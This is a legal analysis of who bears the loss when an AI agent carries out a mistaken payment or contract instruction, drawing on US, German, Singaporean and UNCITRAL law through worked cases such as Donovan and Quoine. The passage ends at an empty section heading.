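# Who should bear losses when an AI agent faithfully executes a mistaken instruction

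## What separates a mistaken instruction from a mistaken execution?

An AI agent is software that acts for a person, for example by booking, buying, filing or paying. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 recorded failures, defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals set by its user. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on text that responds to written requests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

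Some of the payments these agents make will be wrong, and someone will have to bear the loss. Clerks, brokers and banks have long carried out other people's orders, and the rules for allocating losses from mistaken orders or mistaken execution depend largely on whether the person who gave the order or the person who carried it out made the mistake. Most of those rules come from three bodies of law. The law of mistake governs contracts that somebody entered in error, the law of agency governs people who act for others, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted, governs wire and other business transfers between bank accounts.

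### From the user's words to the payment

Suppose a firm pays its suppliers through an AI agent. The firm is the user, meaning the person or firm whose instruction the agent carries out, even if an employee types it. The developer is the company that built the AI model or the agent. There is often also a deployer, the business that offers the agent to users, such as an accounting-software company that connects another company's model to its clients' bank accounts. One company can be both developer and deployer, and a firm that runs an agent in its own back office is both deployer and user. The counterparty is whoever the agent contracts with or pays, here the supplier. The bank holds the account the payment comes from.

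The deployer should be considered separately because it largely decides how much the agent does before a person checks its work. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on that arrangement as well as on the model, so the same model doing the same job may fail differently in two products.

An instruction changes form several times before it becomes a payment. The user types or speaks a sentence. The model interprets it, often after consulting sources such as an inbox or a ledger, and writes a tool call, a short structured request with fields such as payee, account number and amount. Ordinary software runs the tool call and sends a payment order to the bank. For a purchase, the tool call may instead place an order on a seller's website, in which case a contract comes before the payment.

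In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a staff note of the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) separate the language model that produces an instruction from the systems that check and execute it. The model samples its output from a range of probable ones, so identical words can produce different instructions on different occasions. Fixed rules then check the request against the user's mandate, the spending limits and the legal filters, and the payment system settles whatever passes "without modification, optimization, or reinterpretation". Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows it. Under this design, a wrong amount within the firm's spending limit passes the checks as easily as a right one, and no later step corrects it.

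### Meant, said and done

A specification error is a mismatch between what the user meant and the instruction they gave, while an execution error is a mismatch between that instruction and what the agent did. Identifying the type of error does not establish who was at fault. A user may misspeak for understandable reasons, and an agent may depart from its instruction because of a developer's bug, a deployer's careless settings or a dropped network connection.

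Where only the sum is wrong, the two errors add up:

overpayment = (amount said − amount meant) + (amount paid − amount said)

The specification error is the amount the user typed minus the amount they meant, and the execution error is the amount the agent paid minus the amount typed. Suppose a user at a firm means to pay $10,000 but types $100,000, and the agent pays that amount twice. The firm has overpaid by $190,000, of which $90,000 is specification error and $100,000 is execution error. The errors can also cancel. If the agent finds a $10,000 invoice and pays that instead of the typed $100,000, its execution error is minus $90,000 and the firm pays the right amount. But an agent that is allowed to depart from an instruction to fix a user's mistake can also depart from one that was correct.

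Five payment cases show the range. In each of them a firm's AI agent is to pay a supplier $10,000.

| Case | What the user said | What the agent did | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay the supplier $100,000 | Paid $100,000 | Specification |
| 2 | Pay $10,000, with the right name and a stranger's account number | Sent $10,000 to that account number | Specification, with a contradiction inside the instruction |
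| 3 | "Pay the open invoice", when two are open | Paid the one the user did not have in mind | Open to dispute |
| 4 | Pay the supplier $10,000 | Paid $10,000 twice | Execution |
| 5 | Pay the supplier's invoice | Paid a forged invoice | Execution, through a third party's fraud |

In Case 1 the agent's act matched the instruction to the dollar. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, says that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", a line Kolt quotes in an earlier version of *Governing AI Agents*. The agent in Case 1 comes close to being such an automaton, and the firm's only possible complaint is that a better agent would have noticed the extra zero.

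Case 2 is also the user's error, but the name and account number in the instruction identify different people, so following the number means going against the name. Anyone able to compare the name with the account holder could see that something was wrong without knowing what the user intended. In Case 1, nobody could see that from the order alone; they would also need the invoice or some knowledge of what the firm usually pays.

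Case 4 is the clearest execution error of the five because the user did everything right. Case 5 depends on whether the user or the agent selected the forged invoice. If the user asked the agent to pay the supplier's invoice and the agent picked a forgery out of the inbox, the payment does not match the instruction, because the forgery is not the supplier's invoice. If the user was fooled and forwarded the forgery with the words "pay this", the agent followed the instruction and the error is one of specification. The table assumes that the agent selected the forgery.

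*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Chopra and White, 2011) draws a similar distinction, dividing the errors that artificial agents make in contracting into three kinds. In a specification error, the agent applies its rules correctly, but the person who set them chose them badly. In a malfunction error, faulty software or hardware keeps sound rules from producing the intended result. In an induction error, an agent with some discretion generalises from deals its user accepted to a deal its user would reject. Case 1 fits the definition of a specification error, and Case 4 fits that of a malfunction error. An agent would make an induction error if it had seen the firm pay its newest invoice first for a year, and paid the newest first again in the month when the firm wanted the oldest cleared.

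*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts unintended harm by whether it began with the agent, with the person operating it, or with outside content that redirected the agent. The forged invoice belongs in the last category. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes nine labels for a failed test, partly to separate runs in which "the agent chose poorly" from runs in which nobody had supplied a real constraint. Under that scheme, a travel agent that proposes a purchase over a properly recorded budget has failed by its own choice or by exceeding its authority. One that breaks an accessibility rule missing from its materials may have failed because its picture of the world was incomplete. A reviewer can record one main cause and several contributing ones, but people arguing over a single sum of money may not have that option.

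### Why "the open invoice" is hard

Most of the difficulty in Case 3 doesn't arise with older payment software, because anyone can compare the amount entered in a bank's web form with the amount that left the account. Ooi (2019), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, calls software passive when it merely relays its user's terms, and active when it decides whether to contract and on what terms, while the user supplies only rules or objectives. Passive software receives its instruction as a fixed text, but an instruction given to an agent in ordinary language has to be interpreted before anyone can compare it with what the agent did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, open with the contract scholar Ian Macneil's remark that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things".

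Somebody has to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood the instruction, given the information the agent had or could have looked up. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay "the open invoice" when there are two, one due that day and the other in two months. A reasonable reader would probably take the phrase to mean the one due that day, so an agent that pays the other has made an execution error. If instead both invoices came from the same supplier on the same date and the user had forgotten that there were two, nothing the agent knew or could have looked up would favour either, and the instruction failed to identify the invoice the user meant.

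This does not mean the agent carried out the instruction. The phrase "the open invoice" presupposes that there is exactly one. Two were open, so no payment could match the instruction, and there is a good argument that a reasonable reader would have stopped and asked. On that view, Case 3 contains both errors, since the user unknowingly left a choice open and the agent made it without permission. The practical counterargument is that firms delegate routine payments to avoid answering questions about them, and an agent that queries every loose phrase saves them no work. Which argument is stronger may well depend on how much was at stake and how little effort asking would have taken.

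Courts have a working test for this with human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) who wants a document sent by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier. The agent may choose one, because an agent's authority covers what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the agent can probably justify choosing a $95 carrier over a less reliable one at $75. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

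The example only partly applies to Case 3. The principal who names no carrier is content to let the agent choose, but the user with two open invoices cared which one the agent paid and did not know there was a choice to make.

The distinction is also hard to prove. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls a transaction "misauthorized" when the user did delegate something and the agent was genuine, but the result fell outside what the user expected. It predicts that the parties will dispute whether a given payment fits that description. The agent's actions are usually the best documented, because the bank or card network keeps a record. There is also a record of the user's instruction if the deployer stores the original request and the permissions in force when the agent acted. The user's intent leaves no record of its own, so a court can only infer it from evidence such as purchase orders and earlier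 payments.

### Three relations, and no agent among them

One wrong payment can lead to three separate disputes, and the user may win one and lose another. The user and the counterparty may dispute whether the counterparty can keep the money or hold the user to a contract that the agent made. The user and the deployer or developer that supplied the agent may dispute what that company promised and whether the agent performed accordingly. The user and its bank may dispute whether the user authorised the payment and whether the bank carried out the order it received.

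Each of these relations has its own instruction, so the same error can be a mistaken execution in one and a mistaken instruction in another. In Case 4, suppose the agent sends the bank two orders for $10,000. Between the firm and the deployer, this is a mistaken execution, because the firm gave one instruction and the agent ordered two payments. The bank, however, carried out both orders as sent, so for the bank the mistake is in its customer's instructions. Now suppose the agent sends one order and the bank pays it twice, which looks the same on the firm's statement. Here the bank has departed from its instruction, and the deployer is not at fault.

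Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* describes a similar distinction in UK payment law. A consumer who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint has ordinarily authorised it, even if an AI system chose the goods, so they must take any complaint about the choice to someone other than the bank. If an agent selects a subscription upgrade on its own initiative, Coyle would usually treat this as poor performance of a service, and only rarely as fraud.

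Proposals for new rules tend to be clearest about execution. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make the provider of a certified agent responsible for acts outside the agent's scope, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Neither list explicitly includes honest mistakes like the one in Case 1, though these will surely be among the most common problems.

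Under current law an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or defend a lawsuit. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) cites the Restatement's comment that a computer is not an agent "because it is not a person", and treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. Chopra and White argue that artificial agents could have legal personhood, but Seng and Tan object that there is no identifiable thing behind the software that could hold assets or suffer a penalty. That objection is the one that matters in a dispute about money. The human agent in Riedl and Desai's mailing example could be made to repay the missing $50, but when an AI agent overspends, a person or company must cover the loss. The loss stays with the holder of the account that the money left, ordinarily the user, unless some rule moves it to the counterparty, the deployer,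 the developer or the bank.

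## When can someone escape a contract made by mistake, and what changes when software makes it?

Contract law mostly holds people to what they appeared to agree to. A seller who accepts a $500 bid cannot see that the bidder meant $50, and could hardly rely on the sale if the bidder could undo it by saying so afterward. Courts do release people from some contracts even when only one side was mistaken, which is called a unilateral mistake, but legal systems disagree about how far to protect the other side.

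Cases 1 and 3 need a small change before these rules apply, because the law of mistake matters only once the agent makes the contract as well as paying for it. In Case 1, the supplier has a contract for $10,000 and none for the other $90,000, so the firm has no contract to escape for the excess and would claim it back in restitution, the law on recovering mistaken payments. Suppose instead that an employee who means to type $10,000 tells the firm's agent to bid $100,000 for a used machine, and the seller accepts the bid. In Case 3, the firm owed the money on both invoices. Suppose instead that a supplier has sent the firm two quotes, and the employee, who has forgotten one of them, tells the agent to "accept the open quote".

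### The American rule and a mispriced Jaguar

American courts commonly start from section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, which binds a state's courts only if they adopt it. Under section 153 a party may rescind a contract, meaning cancel it and put both sides back where they were, if four things are true:

1. The party was mistaken, at the time of contracting, about a basic assumption on which it made the contract.
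2. The mistake has a material effect on the agreed exchange, to that party's disadvantage.
3. The party does not bear the risk of the mistake under section 154.
4. Either enforcement would be unconscionable, or the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

Under Section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract assigns it to them, if they went ahead knowing that they had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts, or if a court finds it reasonable in the circumstances to leave the risk with them.

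The first Restatement released a mistaken party only if the other side knew of the mistake or had caused it. The unconscionability branch can release that party even if the other side did nothing wrong and noticed nothing unusual. Brian Donovan lost on this ground in the California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001).

A Lexus dealer had told a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in the dealer's advertisement with a 1994 Jaguar at $25,995. The newspaper's staff inserted the new price but left the 1995 model in, so the April 26, 1997 issue advertised that car at $25,995. The dealer had paid $35,000 for it and meant to ask $37,995. Donovan, who had seen similar cars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, took a test drive and offered to pay the advertised price. The salesperson told him the price was a mistake. The sales manager apologised, offered to pay for his fuel and time,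 and quoted $37,016, and Donovan sued.

The court held, four votes to two, that the parties had a contract and that the dealer could rescind it. California forbids car dealers from refusing to sell at the advertised price, so a reader could reasonably take the advertisement as an offer, and Donovan had accepted it by tendering the money. But the price was a basic assumption of the sale, and the dealer's mistake was $12,000, or 32 percent of the intended price.

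The parties disagreed most about who bore the risk of the mistake. The dealer could have checked a proof of the revised page but did not. The court held that carelessness bars relief only when it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. Most people who make a mistake could have avoided it with more care, so denying relief to everyone who was careless would leave almost nobody eligible. On unconscionability, the dealer would have lost more than $9,000 of what it had paid for the car if the contract were enforced, while Donovan would have gained $12,000 for arriving ready to pay.

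That last step is the least predictable part of the rule. Justice Werdegar objected in dissent that the dealer had never asked for rescission, that the parties had not litigated unconscionability at trial, and that enforcement would probably have had little economic effect on the dealer. The majority relied on earlier cases in which builders escaped bids that were too low by 28 percent and by about 7 percent, which suggests that the size of the error alone does little to decide the outcome. Promptness seems to matter more. In all three cases the mistaken party spoke up as soon as it discovered the error, and the other side had lost little or nothing by relying on the price.

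*Donovan* is relevant to AI agents because the newspaper, rather than anyone at the dealership, made the error. Between the dealer and the newspaper, this was an execution error, but the court treated it as the dealer's own mistake in the dispute with Donovan. By the same reasoning, a firm whose agent garbles a correct instruction could plead that error against a counterparty, whether or not it also has a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

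The firm would have more trouble escaping the contract if its agent had chosen badly. The California Supreme Court repeated a distinction from one of the building cases between clerical errors and errors of judgment. Someone held to a contract after a clerical error has to perform an agreement they never meant to make, whereas someone who misjudged gets the agreement they intended. An extra zero is a clerical error, but an agent that surveys the market and settles on an overpriced machine has made something more like an error of judgment. The firm did not intend that particular purchase, but it intended to let the agent choose and knew it would not see the terms first. A counterparty could well argue that this is the "limited knowledge" for which section 154 makes a party answerable.

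The mistyped bid in Case 1 clearly fits the rule. The firm offered ten times what it meant to, the seller would keep a large windfall if the contract stood, and a seller who knows what such machines sell for had reason to suspect the bid. The employee did not knowingly act on limited knowledge, since people who mistype a figure believe they have typed the right one.

A quantity error is a harder case. Suppose the employee meant to order $10,000 of spare parts but ordered $100,000 of them at the ordinary price. The firm gets full value for its money and the supplier makes only its usual margin, so the exchange is not lopsided in the way the Jaguar sale was. The firm's better argument is that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, perhaps because the firm had never before ordered more than $12,000 of parts in a month. The outcome may therefore depend on what the supplier could see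 in its own records.

### Withdraw, but pay for the reliance

German law lets the mistaken party out more easily but makes them pay compensation. Under section 119 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a person may avoid a declaration if they were mistaken about its content or did not intend to make a declaration with that content at all, provided they would not have made it if they had known the facts and judged the matter rationally. The other side need not have known of the mistake, and the result need not be harsh. Section 120 extends this right to a declaration that a messenger or a "facility used for the communication" transmitted incorrectly.

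Under section 121 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the mistaken party must exercise this right without culpable delay after learning of the ground for avoidance. Section 122 then requires that party to compensate the other party for losses from relying on the declaration. The compensation cannot exceed what the other party would have gained from a valid contract, and a party that knew or should have known of the mistake receives nothing.

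Suppose for now that the seller had no reason to suspect the $100,000 bid was a mistake. The seller spends $2,000 on shipping and turns away another buyer at $11,000. When the firm withdraws, that buyer has gone and the best remaining offer is $9,500. By relying on the bid, the seller has lost the $2,000 plus the $1,500 difference between the two offers. The firm pays that $3,500 and escapes a contract that would have cost it $90,000 too much. If German law had governed a binding sale of the Jaguar, the dealer would have kept the car and paid for Donovan's wasted trip, which is roughly what the sales manager offered him on the spot.

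This arrangement is attractive for errors that pass through software. The party who made the error pays for the disruption, so it has a reason to check its instructions, and the other party does not collect a windfall. American judges can get close to the same result. California's code allows a court that grants rescission to order compensation, though Werdegar complained that the majority in *Donovan* had made no provision for any. The German statute requires the payment rather than leaving it to a judge's discretion.

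Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these sections to faulty software in January 2005 (case VIII ZR 79/04). An online retailer had set the price of a notebook computer at €2,650, but its software entered it in the product database as €245. The court allowed the retailer to avoid a sale at the lower price. The sections don't cover mistakes in a person's reasons for making a declaration. A buyer who overestimates what the machine will earn, and bids exactly what they meant to bid, is generally bound by the contract.

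Because of that limit, Section 120 suits the software that Ooi calls passive, which relays its user's terms. Active software settles the terms itself, so it has no earlier message to garble. If an agent wrongly values a machine at $100,000 and bids that amount, the declaration matches what the agent's process produced, and the mistake is in the valuation.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

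The leading judgment on mistaken contracts between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 percent of the market-making on it, placing the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market liquid. Its Quoter program read prices on other exchanges and set Quoine's orders to match.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems but failed to update the Quoter. The Quoter stopped receiving outside prices and no longer placed new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. The alert for this fault was switched off. Customers kept filling the existing orders, and by the night of April 19 few were left.

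The exchange's software monitored customers who traded with borrowed currency. In the emptied market, it calculated that two of them could no longer cover the Ether they had borrowed, so it bought Ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own program had also run short of market data. Maxime Boonen, a director who wrote nearly all of that program, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that it would keep running if the list of orders emptied. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 Bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

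Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible, and Quoine replied that the sales were invalid for unilateral mistake.

Singapore has two versions of that doctrine. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible set of rules that developed alongside the common law, a court may set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

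Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim because, in their view, nobody had been mistaken about a term. Both programs had done exactly what their authors wrote them to do, and the prices were the result. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working, but a false assumption about the circumstances of a contract does not undo it at common law.

The majority then assumed for argument's sake that the mistake was of the right kind, and considered whether B2C2 had known of it. No person at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening, and a program has no knowledge, so the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace each trade back to a decision Boonen had made when he wrote the code. They asked whether, when he set the fallback price,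 he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that.

The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at that price.

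The programmer's knowledge counted from the writing of the code until the moment of contract. A programmer who learned of a counterparty's mistake during that period and let the program keep running, intending to take advantage, could not rely on having been unaware of it earlier. Boonen's email to Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown" did not count because he sent it the morning after the trades. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, but the majority thought this wholly artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs commit them to unknown terms and had not bargained for a right to review the result.

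Lord Mance, dissenting, agreed that there was no mistake about a term but looked to equity instead. He thought the majority's test was nearly impossible for a claimant to meet, because either the programmer must have foreseen the particular breakdown or every conceivable trade at that price must have been a mistake. Judges assessing a deal between people consider market conditions at the time, and he saw no reason to ignore them when computers made the deal. He would have set the trades aside if any reasonable trader, knowing the circumstances, would have recognised at once that they resulted from a fundamental error. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised this.

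The majority's approach gives traders more certainty than Lord Mance's. This matters because a program may resell within minutes what it has just bought, and B2C2's had already sold slightly under a third of the Bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance answered that equity can refuse to undo a sale when doing so would hurt innocent third parties, and that nobody in this case had argued that the resales were an obstacle. I think he has the better argument when a price is as extreme as 250 times the market's, since few honest traders plan their business around keeping such a windfall. His approach is much less helpful when the price is, say, 30 percent below the market's, which a reasonable trader might see as either an error or a bargain.

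An American court could have reached the dissent's result on different grounds, because under section 153 the harshness of the bargain can be enough to let a party escape the contract, even if no one knew of the mistake. B2C2 would still have had a strong reply, because a court might read the irreversibility term as assigning the risk of mistake.

### When nobody programmed the trade

The majority in *Quoine* limited its approach to deterministic programs. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". An agent built on a language model usually falls outside the court's definition of a deterministic program, because the same request can produce different outputs.

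Randomness is probably not the obstacle, however. A developer can turn most of it off, so that the model gives nearly the same answer to the same words every time, and the *Quoine* question would be just as hard to answer. Boonen's state of mind mattered because he had picked the number 10, but nobody picks the price a language model offers for a used machine. The engineers who trained the model never considered such machines, and the deployer that connected it to a marketplace may have written only general instructions about courtesy and spending limits.

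The user is the most plausible substitute for the programmer. The Singapore Court of Appeal once referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which leaves room for treating the user's instruction as the relevant programming. This would cover a user who tells an agent to look for sellers who have misplaced a decimal point and to buy before they notice, but not a user who asks for fifty cheap office chairs and whose agent finds them listed at $4 each instead of $400. By delegating the purchase, the second user would be in a better legal position than if they had seen the listing themselves, because a court could then have found that they knew of the mistake.

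Low and Mik, whom the majority quoted, had warned of this problem in their commentary on the trial judgment. If a party that contracts through software can never know of the other side's mistake, then using software makes it immune from the doctrine, which they thought "cannot be correct". The majority answered this objection only for programs whose author chose the terms, so it still applies to agents without such an author.

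Language-model agents also leave evidence that B2C2's program did not, because many write out intermediate reasoning before they act. A log might contain the sentence "this price appears to be a listing error" just before the purchase. When a human agent learns something in the course of the job, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it too. On Seng and Tan's view, software is only an instrument, so there is no agent whose knowledge could be attributed to the user. Even so, it would be odd for a court to ignore a log showing that the user's own system recorded the mistake and then bought at that price.

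Objective tests avoid most of this trouble. Under section 153 the counterparty need only have had "reason to know" of the mistake, and a listing at a hundredth of the usual price gives a buyer that reason even if no one read it. Lord Mance's reasonable trader serves the same purpose. A court using either test would still have to decide how much information the imagined observer has, for example only the listing, or also the market data and logs available to the agent. The more the observer sees, the more often an agent's good bargains will look like the other party's mistakes, and a business that buys through agents would want some assurance that sellers cannot challenge every cheap sale.

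The doctrine is also hard to apply when the mistaken party is the one using the agent. Suppose the employee correctly types $10,000 but the model bids $100,000. The *Quoine* majority found no mistake about terms because both programs had worked as designed. A seller could argue that the language model also worked as designed, since such systems occasionally produce strange output, and that the firm was wrong only in assuming its agent would follow the instruction. The firm would have a stronger case under *Donovan*, because the price is a basic assumption whether the error came from the employee or the model. Courts in Singapore and California could therefore reach different results on the same bid.

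### The chance to correct a slip

American legislatures dealt with some online mistakes well before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. It gives effect to contracts made through "electronic agents", its term for programs that act without human review, and its Section 10 covers errors.

Under its best-known provision, section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent may avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other party and take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and they must not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this provision. Suppose an employee types 100 instead of 10 on a supplier's website, and the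 site takes the order at once. The employee can undo the order under section 10 if they meet these conditions. If the site first shows a page saying "100 units, confirm?", section 10 gives no such right, and the buyer must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

This provision protects only human beings. The drafters' comments treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which it does not cover. So when a firm's own AI agent orders 100 units instead of 10, neither the agent nor the firm can invoke the provision.

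The statute does not fit the mistyped bid in Case 1 much better, even though a person made the error. It covers only errors made in dealing with someone else's agent, and the employee was dealing with the firm's own. A court might stretch the statute to cover a person who reaches the seller's system through their own agent. Even then, the firm would have trouble, because the seller's site offered a chance to correct the order and the firm's agent, working from the figure of $100,000, confirmed it. A person who meant $10,000 would probably notice the extra zero on a confirmation page, but for an agent given only the mistyped figure, the page would match its instructions.

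A less familiar part of section 10, which covers businesses as well as individuals, may be more useful to firms. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party may avoid an erroneous record that the other would have caught by complying. For example, a firm and its regular supplier could agree that the supplier's system will hold any order above $50,000 until a named person at the firm approves it. If the system let the $100,000 order through without that approval, the firm would have a good claim to be released. Where neither provision applies, section 10 leaves the outcome to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

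### A model law for unexpected actions

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is written for contracts that software makes. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for countries that might enact it. It has legal force only where a legislature has enacted it. Unlike the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the Model Law applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

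Article 7 of the Model Law determines who is treated as having performed an automated system's action. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and that person cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. In unclear cases, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Article 7 does not decide who finally bears a loss. It leaves the consequences to other law, and the Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against the system's provider.

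Under Article 8, the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. The article is optional and appears in square brackets because some of those who prepared the text thought that existing contract law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it.

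The guide describes Article 8 as aimed mainly at AI systems whose output is hard to predict. The article covers a system that works as designed but still produces something unexpected, a situation that was hard to resolve under the reasoning in *Quoine*. Suppose the employee types $10,000 and the agent bids $100,000. The firm could not reasonably have expected that bid. If the seller had listed the machine at $12,000, it could hardly have supposed that the firm expected to bid $100,000, so it could not hold the firm to the contract. A seller in a sealed auction for an unusual machine might have had no way to tell, and the contract would then stand. In this respect Article 8 is narrower than American law after *Donovan*, under which even an innocent counterparty may lose the deal.

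The typed zero is an input error. According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 8 does not cover input errors that a person makes when interacting with an automated system, such as a slip of the finger when ordering on a website. The guide refers readers to Article 14 of the 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. But Article 14, much like section 10 of the American statute, covers errors made in dealing with another party's automated system. Neither Article 8 nor Article 14 therefore covers an employee who mistypes an instruction to the firm's own agent.

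Even without the guide's remark, the firm would have difficulty with the wording of Article 8, because a user who tells an agent to bid $100,000 can reasonably expect it to bid $100,000. The Model Law thus protects users when their software acts unexpectedly, but leaves their own mistakes to the ordinary law of mistake. That division may be sensible, but it means the most advanced text on automated contracts provides no relief in Case 1.

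### What counts as an unexpected outcome?

In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Like the Model Law, these rules are meant for legislatures, but they are broader because they cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant and the contracts the assistant then makes. If the assistant buys the wrong thing, the consumer may have a dispute with the seller or the assistant's supplier, and the rules deal with both relationships.

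The institute is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated May 28, 2026, which the institute has not yet approved. Trading partners could include the terms in a framework agreement, or a marketplace could add them to its rules. The terms bind only those who agree to them, and the drafters note that any later version for consumers would have to take account of the law on unfair terms.

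Like Article 7, the draft starts with the rule that whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what it does. It then offers ways to make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", a phrase that the drafters admit has no settled meaning. They propose three definitions. Option A covers actions outside the parameters or purposes set by the contract itself. Option B covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and its permitted uses. Option C covers actions that deviate from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

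The choice among them would change the result in both cases:

| Definition | Case 1: the user types $100,000 and the agent bids it | Case 3: the agent accepts one of two open quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: outside the contract's parameters or purposes | Unexpected only if the contract limits bids to less than $100,000 | Expected, if the contract lets the agent accept quotes |
| Option B: not reasonable for the parties to expect | Arguable: the sum is strange for such a machine, but the system worked normally | Probably expected, since both quotes were open |
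| Option C: deviates from what the user set | Expected, because the agent bid what the user typed | Depends on what "the open quote" meant |

Option C gives the least help to a user who misspoke, because it compares the agent's action with the mistaken instruction itself. It suits execution errors, such as a bid of $100,000 on an instruction to bid $10,000. It may also be hard on the counterparty, who usually cannot see what the user told the agent and would have to trust the user's records. Option A is the easiest to apply, since both sides can read the limits in their contract. If the contract includes a limit, Option A is also the only one that clearly covers a user who types an extra zero.

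Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also give four versions of what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the outcome does not bind the user. In the second, the user is bound unless they promptly notify the other party, much as a mistaken party in Germany loses the right to withdraw by delaying. The third lets the user keep an unexpected deal that turns out well. In the fourth, the user must object promptly and is released only if both parties agree, so a counterparty who likes the deal can refuse.

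None of the four versions includes anything like section 122 of the German code. Under these terms, a supplier that had bought materials to fill an order could recover nothing if the order turned out to be an unexpected outcome, even if the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem. Article 8 would have protected that supplier. Firms that both buy and sell through agents might accept these terms because they expect to be on each side about equally often. A small supplier that takes orders by email from a large customer's agent would be wise to ask for a clause covering its costs.

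### The forgotten quote

Case 3 is harder to undo under every rule discussed here. Suppose the two quotes were for maintenance, at $10,000 for one year and $30,000 for three, and the agent accepted the second while the employee remembered only the first. The firm was mistaken about something basic, since it believed only one quote was open. But three years of maintenance at a fair price doesn't give the supplier a windfall, so an American court would probably not find the contract unconscionable. The supplier had sent both quotes and received a clear acceptance of one, so it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

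Article 8 leads to the same result. The supplier could not have known that the firm expected something different, and the firm probably could not call the agent's choice unexpected after leaving it open.

The firm has the best chance of escape under German law, though it would have to compensate the supplier for wasted costs. Even there, it would have trouble showing that the acceptance did not have the content it intended. Under section 166 of the code, when a human representative makes a contract, the representative's mistakes generally count and the principal's do not, and a representative who deliberately chose the three-year quote made no mistake. Software is not a representative in that sense, so a court could instead consider the intention of the employee, who never meant to accept a three-year term. Or it could reason that a firm that lets an agent choose has adopted the choice in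 advance.

If the supplier can hold the firm to the contract, the firm must pay $30,000 for maintenance it may only partly need. Its remaining complaint, that the agent should have asked which quote the firm meant, is against the agent's provider.

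## Who pays when an intermediary does exactly what it was told?

A firm that cannot get its money back from the counterparty may try to recover it from whoever carried out its instruction. If that was a human clerk or broker, the claim usually fails under agency law. An agent who obeys a lawful order is not liable for the loss it causes, and the principal may also have to cover the agent's own losses. But a human agent who obeys may still be liable, because they must also interpret the order sensibly and tell the principal some of what they notice.

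### The duties of an obedient agent

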